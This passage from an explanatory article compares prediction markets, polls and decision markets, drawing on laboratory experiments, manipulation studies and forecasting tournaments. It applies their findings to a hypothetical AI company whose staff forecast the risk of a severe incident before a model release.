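The experiment also allows a comparison between a poll and a pool with the same information. When bettors stated their beliefs, their average stated probability was 8.8 percentage points from the correct probability over all betting periods, while the odds were on average 13.8 points away. When observers stated beliefs instead, the odds were closer, at 17.4 points against 20.2 for the observers' average. Part of the poll's advantage among bettors arises because eight one-unit bets can only produce odds in steps of one eighth, and the first bet puts one colour at 100%. It is harder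 to explain away the finding that bettors, who had money on the outcome, gave more accurate probabilities than observers who had watched the same kind of betting. An organiser who runs a pool can therefore ask bettors for probabilities with little extra effort, and may find them more useful than the odds.

### When the auction beat the average

In February 2017, an experiment with 144 students in Innsbruck compared a double auction with a call auction, and the results favoured the double auction. In groups of eight, the students passed round jars of coins, holding each for 15 seconds, and estimated what the coins were worth. The four jars held between €22.35 and €29.26. The experimenters then gave six people in each group more information about the jar. Two learned how many €1 coins it held, two also learned the number of 20-cent coins, and two also learned the number of 5-cent coins. Everyone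 gave a new estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, and then traded virtual jars for three minutes. Half of the groups used a double auction, and the other half used a call auction, with sealed orders and one price for everybody.

Every method's answer was too low. In the first trading period, the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer at the end of the double auction was 4.3% below the true value, and the closing price was 5.1% below. The median estimate was 16.1% too low, the call auction's price 16.7% and the mean estimate 20.9%. These are logarithmic differences, which are slightly larger than ordinary percentages when a value is too low. The double auction's lead over the other methods was highly significant.

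The Innsbruck and Caltech experiments used different kinds of poll. The Innsbruck estimates were one-off answers from people who had not seen anyone else's, like those in an ordinary survey. When the students estimated the same jar again after a period of trading, the median error fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, and after a second period to 11.9%. Some feedback from the group therefore improved the poll, but not enough to match the auction's accuracy. Trading in the auction was also easier than in the eight-outcome problem, because eight traders had only one price to watch.

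The most important difference is probably who knew what. The Caltech students each had a separate sample of tosses, so each toss was about equally informative and averaging was sensible. In Innsbruck, the information was nested. The two best-informed people in each group knew everything the others knew about the coins, and more, like the fifth employee, who has seen all the others' evidence plus a failed test. For example, they knew that one jar, which contained €24.51, held at least €23.25. An average gives these two people a quarter of the weight. In an auction, they can keep buying as long as someone is willing to sell for less than €23.25, and they did earn more from trading than the rest.

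All of the errors were underestimates, as is usual with jars of coins, so any method that tends to give higher numbers will look more accurate here. The experimenters acknowledge that their data can't show whether the double auction produces better estimates or just higher ones. A test with something that people overestimate would settle this. The students were also estimating an amount of money, whereas a release decision requires the probability of an event.

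### Can a price pick up scattered hints?

An older question behind these comparisons is whether small laboratory markets combine information at all. The earlier puzzle with outcomes x, y and z is a version of a design that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder used in 1988, when they found that prices could lead traders to the right answer. *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) extends that design to two separate markets linked by uninformed intermediaries, and still starts from the view that markets can aggregate information under difficult conditions.

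*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several experiments in which traders had only one asset to trade, instead of a contract on each outcome, and prices ended up far from the correct value. A company that runs a single contract on "severe incident" has a market more like these experiments than like those with a contract on each outcome.

In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2011), eight people traded a contract over nine periods, and a new clue about its value arrived after every period but the last. When the clues went privately to one trader at a time, in random order, the price reflected none of the information. It settled at a level the group had come to treat as normal and stayed there, although the traders had enough evidence between them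 to correct it. Prices began to reflect the clues only when half of the traders held them.

The jar experiment also had groups of eight, and two informed people were enough to bring the price close to the true value. The results probably differ because the evidence was stronger in the jar experiment. Someone who knows that a jar holds at least €23.25 can safely buy at €20, but someone who has one inconclusive clue out of eight and sees that the price has not moved for several periods has good reason to doubt the clue. In the company, a double auction would therefore have a better chance of working if the fifth employee had seen a decisive test result. If each of the five has only noticed something slightly odd about the model, the laboratory evidence favours several rounds of polling.

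## Laboratory tests of whether prices match traders' beliefs

The experiments described so far scored each mechanism by how close it came to the answer that the pooled clues supported. A company might instead open a market to find out what its staff think. In theory, a price equals the average belief only if traders have logarithmic utility and learn nothing from the price. Mantovani and Filippin tested both conditions with 440 people in Milan.

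### Eleven clues about one urn

Each market had 11 traders and ran for 12 periods. In each period, the experimenters picked one of four urns with equal probability. The urns held 47, 49, 51 and 53 blue marbles out of 100. People traded a contract that paid 100 units if most of the marbles in the chosen urn were blue, so a price of 30 corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each trader received a different number within five of the true number of blue marbles. If 47 were blue, the 11 traders received the numbers from 42 to 52.

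Someone whose clue is 45 or less knows that the contract is worthless. A clue of 46 or 47 rules out only the urn with 53 blue marbles, so the chance of a blue majority is one in three. Clues from 48 to 52 fit all four urns, so the chance stays at 50%. Clues above 52 work the same way in the other direction. Anyone who saw all 11 clues would know which urn it was.

The group's average belief is therefore well away from both 50% and the truth:

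| Blue marbles | Average belief | Pooled clues | Predicted price, bold traders | Predicted price, cautious traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 29% | 0% | 40 | 25 |
| 49 | 41% | 0% | 47 | 38 |
| 51 | 59% | 100% | 53 | 62 |
| 53 | 71% | 100% | 60 | 75 |

The last two columns assume that nobody learns from the price. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters first let people bet some of 200 units on a gamble with an even chance of paying 2.5 times the stake. They then put the bolder half of each session in one market and the more cautious half in another, without telling them why.

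Half of the markets used a three-minute double auction, and the others used a two-minute call auction with sealed orders. Traders in a call auction see no price until trading is over, so Mantovani and Filippin expected the call auction price to match the average belief. They expected traders in the double auction to learn from one another and push the price closer to the truth.

### A match on average

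Prices came closer to the average belief in the double auction than in the call auction. Double-auction closing prices did not differ significantly from the average belief for any of the four urns, while call-auction prices stayed nearer to 50 and differed significantly for three. Double-auction prices started at about the level where call auctions cleared and moved towards the average belief during the three minutes.

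The price was closer to the average belief than to the truth in 90% of double-auction periods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a price stuck at 50 would pass the same test. Call-auction prices passed in 97% of periods, even though they matched the average belief less well than double-auction prices did.

Prices also match the average belief only across many markets. In 22% of double-auction periods the price was on the wrong side of 50, whereas an average of correctly calculated beliefs is always on the right side. Mantovani and Filippin also paid people to state their probabilities before trading. The mean answers in the double-auction groups were 30%, 43%, 60% and 73% for the four urns, very close to the correct averages. So a company that wants to know the average belief and will run only one market does better to ask people directly.

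Attitudes to risk made little difference. Theory predicted that prices in cautious and bold markets would be about 15 points apart for two of the urns and 9 for the other two. In the double auction, the cautious markets' prices were further from 50 than the bold markets' by 3.9, 3.7 and 0.8 points for the first three urns, and closer by 0.2 points for the fourth. The difference was not significant. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a single gamble is a crude measure of attitude to risk. Still, the choice between the mean and the log-odds average may matter less in real markets than it does in theory, where it depends on how cautious traders are.

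People in the call auction bet about half of their money, whereas risk-neutral traders would have bet everything. Participants bet more when the price was further from their belief, and the more cautious among them bet less. The prices still resembled those of risk-neutral traders, which would be 45 for the urn with 47 blue marbles and 50 for the one with 49. Mantovani and Filippin conclude that people traded as if they knew less than they did. For example, someone who gives a blue majority a 4% chance may bid as if it were 25%.

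### What trading did to the traders

After each market closed, people stated their probabilities again before learning which urn it was. Those whose clue proved the contract was worthless raised their average estimate of its chance of paying from 4% before the double auction to 13% afterwards. Those who could be sure it would pay went from 98% to 90%. In the call auction, the same two groups moved further, to 16% and 84%.

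These people had conclusive evidence, but a few minutes of trading made them doubt it. In both kinds of auction, a randomly chosen trader was significantly less accurate after trading than before. Beliefs moved towards the price in almost every case, whichever side of the price the truth was on. The variance of beliefs among people with different clues also fell by 21% to 25%. The same can happen in a poll if the organiser shows people only numbers between rounds.

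Double-auction prices became more accurate during trading even though traders' beliefs became less accurate. Mantovani and Filippin's explanation is that people traded far too timidly at first. The trader who believed 4% but bid as if the probability were 25% might end up believing 13% and bidding accordingly, which is closer to the truth than the first bid. The researchers can't say why people traded more boldly later. Competition may have forced traders to offer better prices, or seeing other people's orders may have made the market less confusing.

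If this is right, the match between the price and the average belief is partly a coincidence. Bids moved away from 50 while beliefs moved towards it, and the two met roughly at the average belief. Mantovani and Filippin say that nothing guarantees they would meet exactly there.

The fifth employee, who thinks a severe incident is 60% likely, could be in the same position as the traders with decisive clues. If the market settles at 16 or 20 cents, that employee may become less worried, and the other four slightly more worried. A survey taken after trading would then show more agreement among the staff, although none of them had learned anything new about the model.

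### Markets that found the answer

Other laboratory markets have done much better than an average. The best-known evidence is from Plott and Sunder (1988), *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. Their traders faced the earlier puzzle with outcomes x, y and z, in which the two halves of the group could work out the answer by combining what they knew. In theory, prices should have revealed the answer in all three of the study's market designs.

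Prices revealed the answer in two of the market designs, one with a separate contract on each outcome and one with a single contract that paid everyone the same. They did not when a single contract paid different people different amounts. A high bid is then hard to interpret, since the bidder may have good evidence or may just have more to gain.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data, and largely failed to reproduce the original results. An early draft of the paper, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, compares the prices. In one market, a contract on outcome X paid 230 francs, the laboratory's currency, to the traders who valued it most. If those traders had relied only on their private information, they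 should have paid 146 for it. In the fifth period, when X was the true outcome, the average price was 215 in the original experiment and 107 in the replication.

According to a later draft, someone who began with even odds that prices fit the pooled information better than private information should have put the probability at 95% after the original experiment and 0.2% after the replication. The calculation assumes that any real effect is as large as the one Plott and Sunder found, so it understates the probability if the effect is real but smaller. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations* also mentions that the two experiments drew on different student populations, and that markets with more reflective traders tend to have better prices.

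Corgnet and colleagues then combined the two features in new markets, where each outcome had its own contract and every contract paid everyone the same, as is usual in prediction markets. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to those predicted from pooled information than to those predicted from private information. One contract, worth 525 when its outcome occurred, sold for an average of 230 the first time that happened and 510 the last time. Given what had happened to Plott and Sunder's result, Corgnet and colleagues call in their draft for an independent replication before anyone relies on this one.

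### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

*Information aggregation in Arrow–Debreu markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2017) provides some supporting evidence from a harder puzzle. The experimenters divided 12 traders into three groups and randomly labelled each group X or O. Traders could see the other two groups' labels but not their own. They traded four contracts, on whether the number of X groups was 0, 1, 2 or 3.

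Suppose all three groups are X. Everyone sees two X groups, so everyone gives 2 and 3 a 50% chance each. A poll would show everyone agreeing on 50%, whichever pooling rule the organiser used. To work out that the answer is 3, a trader has to notice that nobody is bidding for the contract on 1. If the answer were 2, the members of the two X groups would see only one other X group and would be bidding for that contract.

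The right contract had the highest final price in 23 of 35 markets in the first five rounds and 29 of 35 in the last five. Traders learned the true answer after every round, which probably explains some of the improvement. Markets in which everyone started with the same beliefs did about as well as the others, although there were only 17 of them.

In this experiment, the price indicated the right answer more often than most traders gave it. When asked for the answer after trading, 51% of traders were right in the early rounds and 71% in the later ones, although they had all just seen the prices. About a quarter of the traders were right in at least nine rounds out of ten. These traders also bought the right contract more often and made more money, so a minority who understood the puzzle may have been enough to move the price.

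Even so, the prices were poor probabilities. The four contracts together were worth exactly 100, but their final prices added up to an average of 216 in the early rounds and 119 in the later rounds. Traders could not sell contracts they did not own, so those who thought a contract was overpriced had limited ability to push its price down. A manager could have used these prices to pick the most likely outcome, but not to check whether a risk was above 10%.

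### What separates the two kinds of result

Mantovani and Filippin's contract paid every holder the same amount, and traders could sell it without owning it, which makes a single yes/no contract equivalent to a pair of contracts on "yes" and "no". Their markets had the two features that worked for Corgnet and colleagues, but prices still reflected no more than the average belief.

One likely reason is that their traders learned only at the end of the session which urns had been used, so they traded for 12 periods without being able to find out what a price of 35 meant. The successful markets paid out after every period, so traders could learn that a contract whose price was rising usually turned out to be the right one.

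The clues were also harder to infer from the price in the urn markets. In Plott and Sunder's design, the market has only two kinds of clue at a time, each held by half of the traders, and everyone wants the contract on the true outcome. In the urn markets, 11 people had 11 different clues, and five of these were useless for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles. A price of 40 could come from strong evidence that few people held, weak evidence that many held, or timid bidding.

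Traders who know the answer can't move the price all the way to the correct value by themselves if they have little money. With 47 blue marbles, four of the 11 traders knew that the contract was worthless. At a price of 29, each had enough money to sell about 14 contracts, and the five traders with useless clues were willing to buy them because they thought the contract was worth 50. The price can reach zero only if the buyers wonder why anybody is selling so cheaply.

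That can happen even when the people with complementary clues never meet. In the 2025 experiment by Choo and colleagues, with 216 students in Shanghai, prices in two separate markets came to reflect the combined evidence, although only uninformed intermediaries could trade in both. This took several rounds of experience when two intermediaries linked the markets, but happened from the start when six did. Unlike the traders in Milan, most of these participants learned the truth. After trading, between 74% and 95% named the right outcome, depending on their role and the round, whereas their own clues alone would have given them at best an even chance.

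A price can therefore summarize traders' beliefs accurately and still be a poor forecast. With 47 blue marbles, a price of 29 matches the average belief, but the pooled evidence supports a price of zero. An observer who knew that prices in these markets behaved like averages could correct for this by treating any price below 50 as a "no", which would have been right in almost four out of five double-auction periods. In the three-group puzzle, a price near 100 would be an excellent forecast but a bad summary of what people believed when the market opened, since none of them was more than 50% sure.

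The company's market on a severe incident is more like the one in Milan, because the evidence is mostly a matter of degree and the staff have never traded on a question like this and then seen the answer. A few practice markets on questions that resolve within days would give them some experience interpreting prices. The company should also ask all five for a sealed probability estimate before trading starts. It would then know their average belief regardless of the price, and it would have a record of the 60% estimate from before the person who made it saw a price of 20 cents and began to doubt it.

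## Forecasters with a stake in the decision

The five employees care about being right, but also about what the company does with their forecast. One may have a bonus that depends on the launch, while another may want to stop a model they consider dangerous. Both know the company will hold the model back if the group's probability exceeds 10%, so each has a reason to give a number they don't believe.

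### Moving a poll

When five people's answers are averaged, any one answer above 50% puts the group over the 10% limit. If the fifth employee sticks to 60%, the mean is at least 12%, so the other four can't get the model released even if they all answer zero. In a poll of 100 people, one person can move the mean by at most one percentage point. Using the median amounts to a majority vote, so any three of the five who want the launch can get it by agreeing to answer 5%.

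With the log-odds average, another employee can offset the fifth employee's exaggeration by exaggerating in the other direction. If the fifth employee says 99% and the employee at 2% says 0.01%, the average is 7.3% and the model ships.

Scoring employees for accuracy discourages them from understating the risk of an incident but not from overstating it, because the company can score the forecast only if it releases the model. An employee who stops the release by saying 99% never gets a bad score, while one who gets the model released by saying 0.01% may get a terrible score if an incident follows.

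### Paying people to push the price

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory test of markets in which some traders want a particular price. People traded a single contract, and some received an extra payment that depended on the median transaction price. These traders made biased offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. But Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that such single-contract markets did not fully combine traders' information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy for manipulators to reduce.

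Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, got the opposite result. They added forecasters who watched the trading without taking part, then made costly investments based on what they had seen. Without manipulators, the prices were inaccurate but still improved the forecasts. With manipulators, the prices contained no information, and inexperienced forecasters' predictions were negatively correlated with the truth.

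Funding and incentives probably explain much of the difference. Hanson's manipulators received their bonus on top of their trading profits, so distorting the price still cost them some of those profits. Deck and his co-authors describe their manipulators as "single-minded" and "well-funded", and other traders can correct a price only while they have money left to bet against it.

In theory, a manipulator can even make a prediction market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know. The others allow for the manipulator's average bias, so that bias doesn't affect the price. When the others are more uncertain about the target, informed traders can make more money at the manipulator's expense, so more people take the trouble to become informed. This requires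 a supply of people who could become informed. A company with five forecasters doesn't have one, but a public market might. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a wide variety of trading strategies in two years of transactions on Intrade's market for the 2012 US presidential election, although they still consider such markets potentially vulnerable to rich partisans.

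### When managers stop trusting the price

Choo and his co-authors studied what decision-makers do when they suspect manipulation. They used the familiar puzzle with outcomes x, y and z, in which each half of the traders can rule out a different wrong answer. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers, who saw the transaction prices and then voted on a policy. Managers earned 400 units for choosing the policy that matched the true outcome, lost 400 for choosing a different policy, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if it has at least a 62.5% chance of being right.

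In eight of the 14 periods, two of the traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that the manipulators knew to be wrong. In half of the sessions, everybody learned at the start of each period whether there were manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| Manipulators in the market? | Right contract had the highest price | Managers voted with the price | Managers kept the status quo | Managers voted against the price |
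|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 2% | 8% |
| No, but people suspected it | 95% | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Yes, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Yes, but people only suspected it | 68% | 58% | 21% | 21% |

Suspicion alone did not make the ranking of prices less reliable, but it cost the managers a lot. Their votes were worth an average of 237 units, when always backing the contract with the highest price would have earned them 374. With real manipulators, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have earned by ignoring the market, although trusting the price would have earned them between 130 and 230.

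The manipulators made the prices less clear but generally couldn't push the price of a wrong contract above that of the right one. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, the highest-priced contract was the right one in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators. The manipulators still gained, making 605 units on average when everyone knew about them and 667 when people only suspected they were there, compared with the 250 they would have made if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

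Choo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets did better, but both the participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

The company's own market would be cheap to manipulate. Suppose it uses a market scoring rule with *b* at $100, the price is 15%, and an employee who also believes 15% wants the launch. Pushing the price down to 9.99% costs that employee $1.23 on average, which is less than most launch bonuses. The usual defence against manipulation is that a colleague who believes 15% could earn the same $1.23 on average by pushing the price back up. In the experiment with managers, contracts paid out whichever policy won the vote, but the company's contracts pay out only if it releases the model. A colleague who pushes the price back to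 15% therefore stops the release, gets a refund and earns nothing.

### What "incident, if released" measures

In a decision market, prices help decide which action someone takes. The company's contract could be "incident, if released", which pays $1 if the company releases the model and there is a severe incident, and refunds the buyer if the company doesn't release it. Traders can ignore the cases where they get a refund, so the price estimates the probability of an incident given that the company releases the model. That probability may differ from the risk the company would take by releasing it.

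For example, suppose one model in five has a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 50% chance of causing an incident, and a sound one has a 2.5% chance. If the company released every model, 12% of releases would lead to an incident. But the company has a final review that stops three out of four flawed models. Out of every 100 models, it releases 80 sound ones and five flawed ones, which cause 4.5 incidents on average, or 5.3% of releases. Traders who know about the review should set the price at 5.3 cents. If a manager takes this price as the risk of releasing the model and skips the review because the risk is so low, the risk rises to 12%.

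The price can also overstate the danger of a release. If the company tends to release models just after a rival's launch, when its staff are rushed, the price includes the danger of rushing, which a calm release would avoid.

The company can remove this gap by promising to base the release decision only on the price. Traders then learn nothing about the model from its release that the price doesn't already show. But this promise also gives traders control over whether their own contracts count.

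### Stopping just short of the limit

Suppose the price is 9% and a trader believes 14%. The trader has no bonus and no opinion about the launch, and only wants to make money from the forecast. In an ordinary market with *b* at $100, moving the price to 14% would earn $1.33 on average. Here it would stop the release and earn nothing. If the trader stops at 9.99%, the company releases the model, and the expected profit is

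100 × [0.14 × ln(0.0999/0.09) + 0.86 × ln(0.9001/0.91)] = $0.52.

So the trader stops at 9.99%, and the company concludes that the model is within its limit. The fifth employee, who puts the probability at 60%, would make $5.82 on average by doing the same. A final price just under 10% could therefore come from a trader who believes the probability is almost anything above 10%.

A trader can also profit by lowering a high price. If the price is 15% and a trader believes 12%, an honest correction to 12% earns nothing, because 12% is still over the limit. Moving the price to 9.99% earns 16 cents on average, and the model is released even though the trader's estimate and the previous price were both over the limit.

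Many people would give up 52 cents to keep a dangerous model from being released, so conscience may solve the problem when the sums are this small. But the company offers the payment so that it doesn't have to rely on employees' good intentions, and here it rewards them for hiding a risk.

The same thing can happen when there are several options. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the higher price in a market on whether they would finish a project on time. Developer A is at 60 cents and developer B at 80. An expert thinks that B's price is correct but that A's should be 70. The expert can raise A's price to 70 cents and push B's below 70. The manager then hires A, the expert expects a profit on A, and the trades on B are void, so they cost nothing. Abraham Othman and Tuomas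 Sandholm proved in 2010 that experts can gain in this way when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

### Leaving the decision partly to chance

Yiling Chen and her co-authors found a way to restore forecasters' incentive to be honest. The decision-maker uses the prices to set the probability of each action, keeps every probability above zero, and divides the payouts by the probability of the action taken. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes this method for choosing which scientific studies to repeat. In its simplest version, each study has a 5% chance of being chosen, and bets on the chosen studies pay 20 times as much.

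Suppose the company has a 95% chance of releasing the model if the price is 10% or less, and a 5% chance if it is higher. The trader who believes 14% can now move the price to 14% and have a 1 in 20 chance of being paid 20 times the usual amount. These factors cancel out, so the expected profit is again $1.33. Stopping at 9.99% still earns only 52 cents on average, so the trader does better by moving the price to 14%.

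Keeping forecasters honest this way means that the company must sometimes release a model that they consider too dangerous. That may be acceptable for scientific studies, where the worst result is a wasted replication, but few companies would want to tell the public that they released a model because of a random draw. A company might also refuse to release the model when the draw requires it. If traders expect a refusal, they will again see nothing to gain from any price over the limit.

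*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a mechanism that may avoid the lottery, because the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. It assumes that she has her own evidence, of the same kind as the experts' but independent of it. An AI company could try something similar by asking its staff to forecast the result of an outside safety test that will take place whether or not it releases the model. Every forecaster would then get a score, even if the release were blocked. However, the forecasts would only be as useful as the test, and a model can pass a test and still cause an incident.

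### Do people exploit the rule?

Teschner and colleagues tested this with people they recruited online. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and participants knew the number in each. Participants traded with an automated market maker, and then a computer drew a ball from one urn. In some versions, the computer always drew from the urn with the higher price for a black ball. The experimenters excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules.

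In the first experiment, each person traded alone. When the computer drew from the higher-priced urn, that urn was the worse one 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and traders had no decision to manipulate. The increase came from rounds in which misleading the computer was profitable. Making the higher-priced urn only more likely to be chosen didn't help. The worse urn had the higher price about as often (21.5%), and the added randomness meant the computer drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time.

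In the second experiment, people traded in pairs, so each risked having the other undo a manipulation. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that it is not a substantial problem in practice. However, the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. In rounds where manipulation was profitable, the two prices' combined error was 0.6 points lower than when the choice of urn was random, with a standard error of 5. The estimate is therefore compatible with the increase of nearly 6 points they had found for people trading alone. Both members of a pair also knew the contents of the urns, so each could tell when the other had distorted a price. If only one of the company's employees has seen a failed test, nobody else knows that the price needs correcting.

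*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023), a Massey University thesis, gave people partial information instead. Groups of four traded contracts on whether each of two urns was a red type (eight red balls and two blue) or a blue type (the reverse). Two members of each group had each seen one ball from the first urn, and the other two had each seen one ball from the second. For a third of the 96 participants, the markets paid out on both urns. For another third, they paid out only on the urn with the higher price for "red". For the rest, that urn had a 75% chance of being chosen and the other had 25%, and correct contracts paid $1.33 and $4 respectively to make up for the difference.

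| | Both urns pay | Only the urn with the higher price pays | 75/25 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the price | 20 points | 25 points | 22 points |
| Price of "red" when both balls were blue (correct value 6%) | 19% | 36% | 29% |

The error was significantly larger when only the higher-priced urn paid than when both did. The lottery's error fell between the two and was not significantly different from either. Most of the extra error occurred when the evidence about an urn was bad. Two blue balls meant that the urn was almost certainly blue, but buying "blue" made the urn less likely to be chosen, and the contract paid only if it was. People in these markets held fewer blue contracts and put most of their money on one of the two urns. For a company, the equivalent would be a market in which nobody wants to bet that the model is unsafe, because the bet pays only if the company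 ignores it.

The experiment has two limitations. Contracts on the urn that wasn't chosen became worthless, whereas the company would refund its traders, so the participants had a stronger reason to back an urn and then promote it. The statistical tests also count each of the 384 markets as a separate observation, although only 32 people took part in each version. In a third experiment, from a 2016 thesis by Eskil Forsell that ElKashef summarises, groups of six traded five contracts on a range of values. Both kinds of decision market were less accurate than an ordinary prediction market, and using a lottery made no significant difference. Together, the experiments show that tying payouts to the decision can make prices less accurate, but they don't show that the theoretical remedy fixes the problem.

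### Betting on something you control

Employees can also influence whether an incident happens, or whether the company records it as severe. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyse a small case that fits the second possibility well. In it, Alice and Bob will each vote on whether an event was severe, and a contract pays the average of their votes, which is $0, 50 cents or $1. Alice can trade first with an automated market maker whose price starts at 50 cents. Bob may or may not trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

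Suppose *b* is $10 and Alice moves the price to 80 cents. She will now vote "severe", whatever she thinks of the event, because that raises the value of her contracts. If Bob then moves the price to $1 and also votes "severe", he earns $2.23 and Alice earns $4.70. Their total, $6.93, is the most the sponsor can lose. Alice can go no higher than 80 cents, because above that price Bob would do better to vote the other way and bring the price back to 50 cents.

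If Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore picks 20 or 80 cents in advance, and the price carries almost no information about the event. She sets an informative price only if she expects Bob to stay out and vote honestly. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses a quadratic scoring rule, the chance that Bob stays out must exceed 95% for her to do this.

The simplest precaution is to keep anyone who will classify incidents out of the market. Excluding the engineers who run the safeguards is harder, because they know the most about whether the safeguards will fail. Chakraborty and Das note that traders sometimes have better information precisely because they can affect the outcome.

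An engineer who holds "no incident" contracts has an extra reason to keep the safeguards working, but also a reason not to report a failure. Someone who holds "incident" contracts profits from the failure. If the market opens at 5% with *b* at $10, an employee who buys until the price is 50% makes $23 if there is an incident. At *b* = $1,000, which would give people far more reason to investigate the model, the profit is about $2,300. The lottery makes this worse, because with a 5% chance of release and payouts 20 times as large, the same employee would make about $460 at *b* = $10 from an incident after a release that the forecasters had advised against.

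A company can limit the temptation by capping how many "incident" contracts each person may hold, but a low cap also limits how far someone with evidence of danger can move the price. A scored poll creates a milder form of the temptation, since a person who forecast a 60% chance of an incident gets a better score if one happens. Paying everyone a fixed fee for their estimate removes the financial reason to want an incident, but it also removes the financial reason to think carefully about the estimate.

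## Randomised tournaments: markets against polls on real events

Volunteers who forecast foreign elections usually have no bonus that depends on the result and no way to affect it, so tournaments on world events avoid most of the conflicts of interest that employees have. They test how accurate polls and markets are when people only want to be right. The best evidence comes from a competition between five university-based teams that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments with them.

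In the main experiment, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a prediction poll to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may know or care more than people who answer surveys. The market was a double auction without real money, while poll members stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The organisers ranked traders by their earnings and poll members by Brier score. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that each season lasted ten months and that teams had up to 15 members. After each season, the organisers had the most accurate 2%, the "superforecasters", work separately.

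In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll answers. But team polls beat the market after an algorithm gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good track records, and recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest at the start of long questions. In his Scientific American article *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20%.

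Some of that lead may come from teamwork, because the traders had no teams. *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that collaboration improved forecasts in the same competition. *research summary prediction polling*, a digest of the project's papers, puts the gain from teams at about 10%, and the gain from the algorithm at 35% over an unweighted average. A 10% gain would be enough to explain the lower end of Atanasov's range. A fairer test would have the same people trade and state probabilities.

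### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues ran such a test in the tournament's third year, reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019). They assigned 535 volunteers to a double auction and made them state a probability before every order. The data cover 113 yes/no questions, such as whether India or Brazil would get a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Anyone who forecast at least 25 events got a $250 gift card, regardless of accuracy.

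The traders seem to have taken the question about their beliefs seriously, even though nobody paid them for accurate answers. Only 16% of their orders would have lost money if their stated beliefs were right, and traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more from trading.

The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores on the earlier scale. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

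| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, recalibrated with *a* = 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the recalibrated poll | 0.210 |

Dropping the old answers removed almost half of the gap between the simple mean and the full algorithm. The simple mean counted answers people had given months earlier, so its poor score was partly due to stale answers rather than bad judgment. A market doesn't need to drop old answers, because the latest trade sets its price.

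Weighting people by their track records helped nearly as much, and was the step that put the poll ahead of the market. The organisers gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1, based on the accuracy of their earlier forecasts, and raised it to the fourth power. Someone with a weight of 0.55 therefore counted less than a tenth as much as the best forecaster. In his article, Atanasov says about 20 questions are enough to tell who is skilled. He also found that accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, and that people who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably better than others.

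Recalibrating with the formula that pushes an average away from 50% contributed only about a tenth of the improvement. It might have helped more if the organisers had applied it before the other two steps. The same formula did not make the market's prices more accurate.

The finished, recalibrated poll's score was 7.5% lower (better) than the market's. (The article's text gives 12%, which doesn't match its scores.) The difference is equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The average of the poll and the price scored no better than the poll alone, but it beat the price by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.004) and did better on 85% of the questions. This suggests that the poll did slightly better than the price on most questions and much worse on a few, and that averaging made those losses smaller.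 A company worried about severe incidents should give more weight to those few large misses than to the small gains.

The traders stated their beliefs after seeing the best bids and offers, so their answers could reflect information from the market. The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking traders for probabilities adds something to the price, but it can't show that a poll would do as well without a market to look at. The two-season experiment is better evidence on that point because people other than the traders answered its polls.

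### Early questions and thin markets

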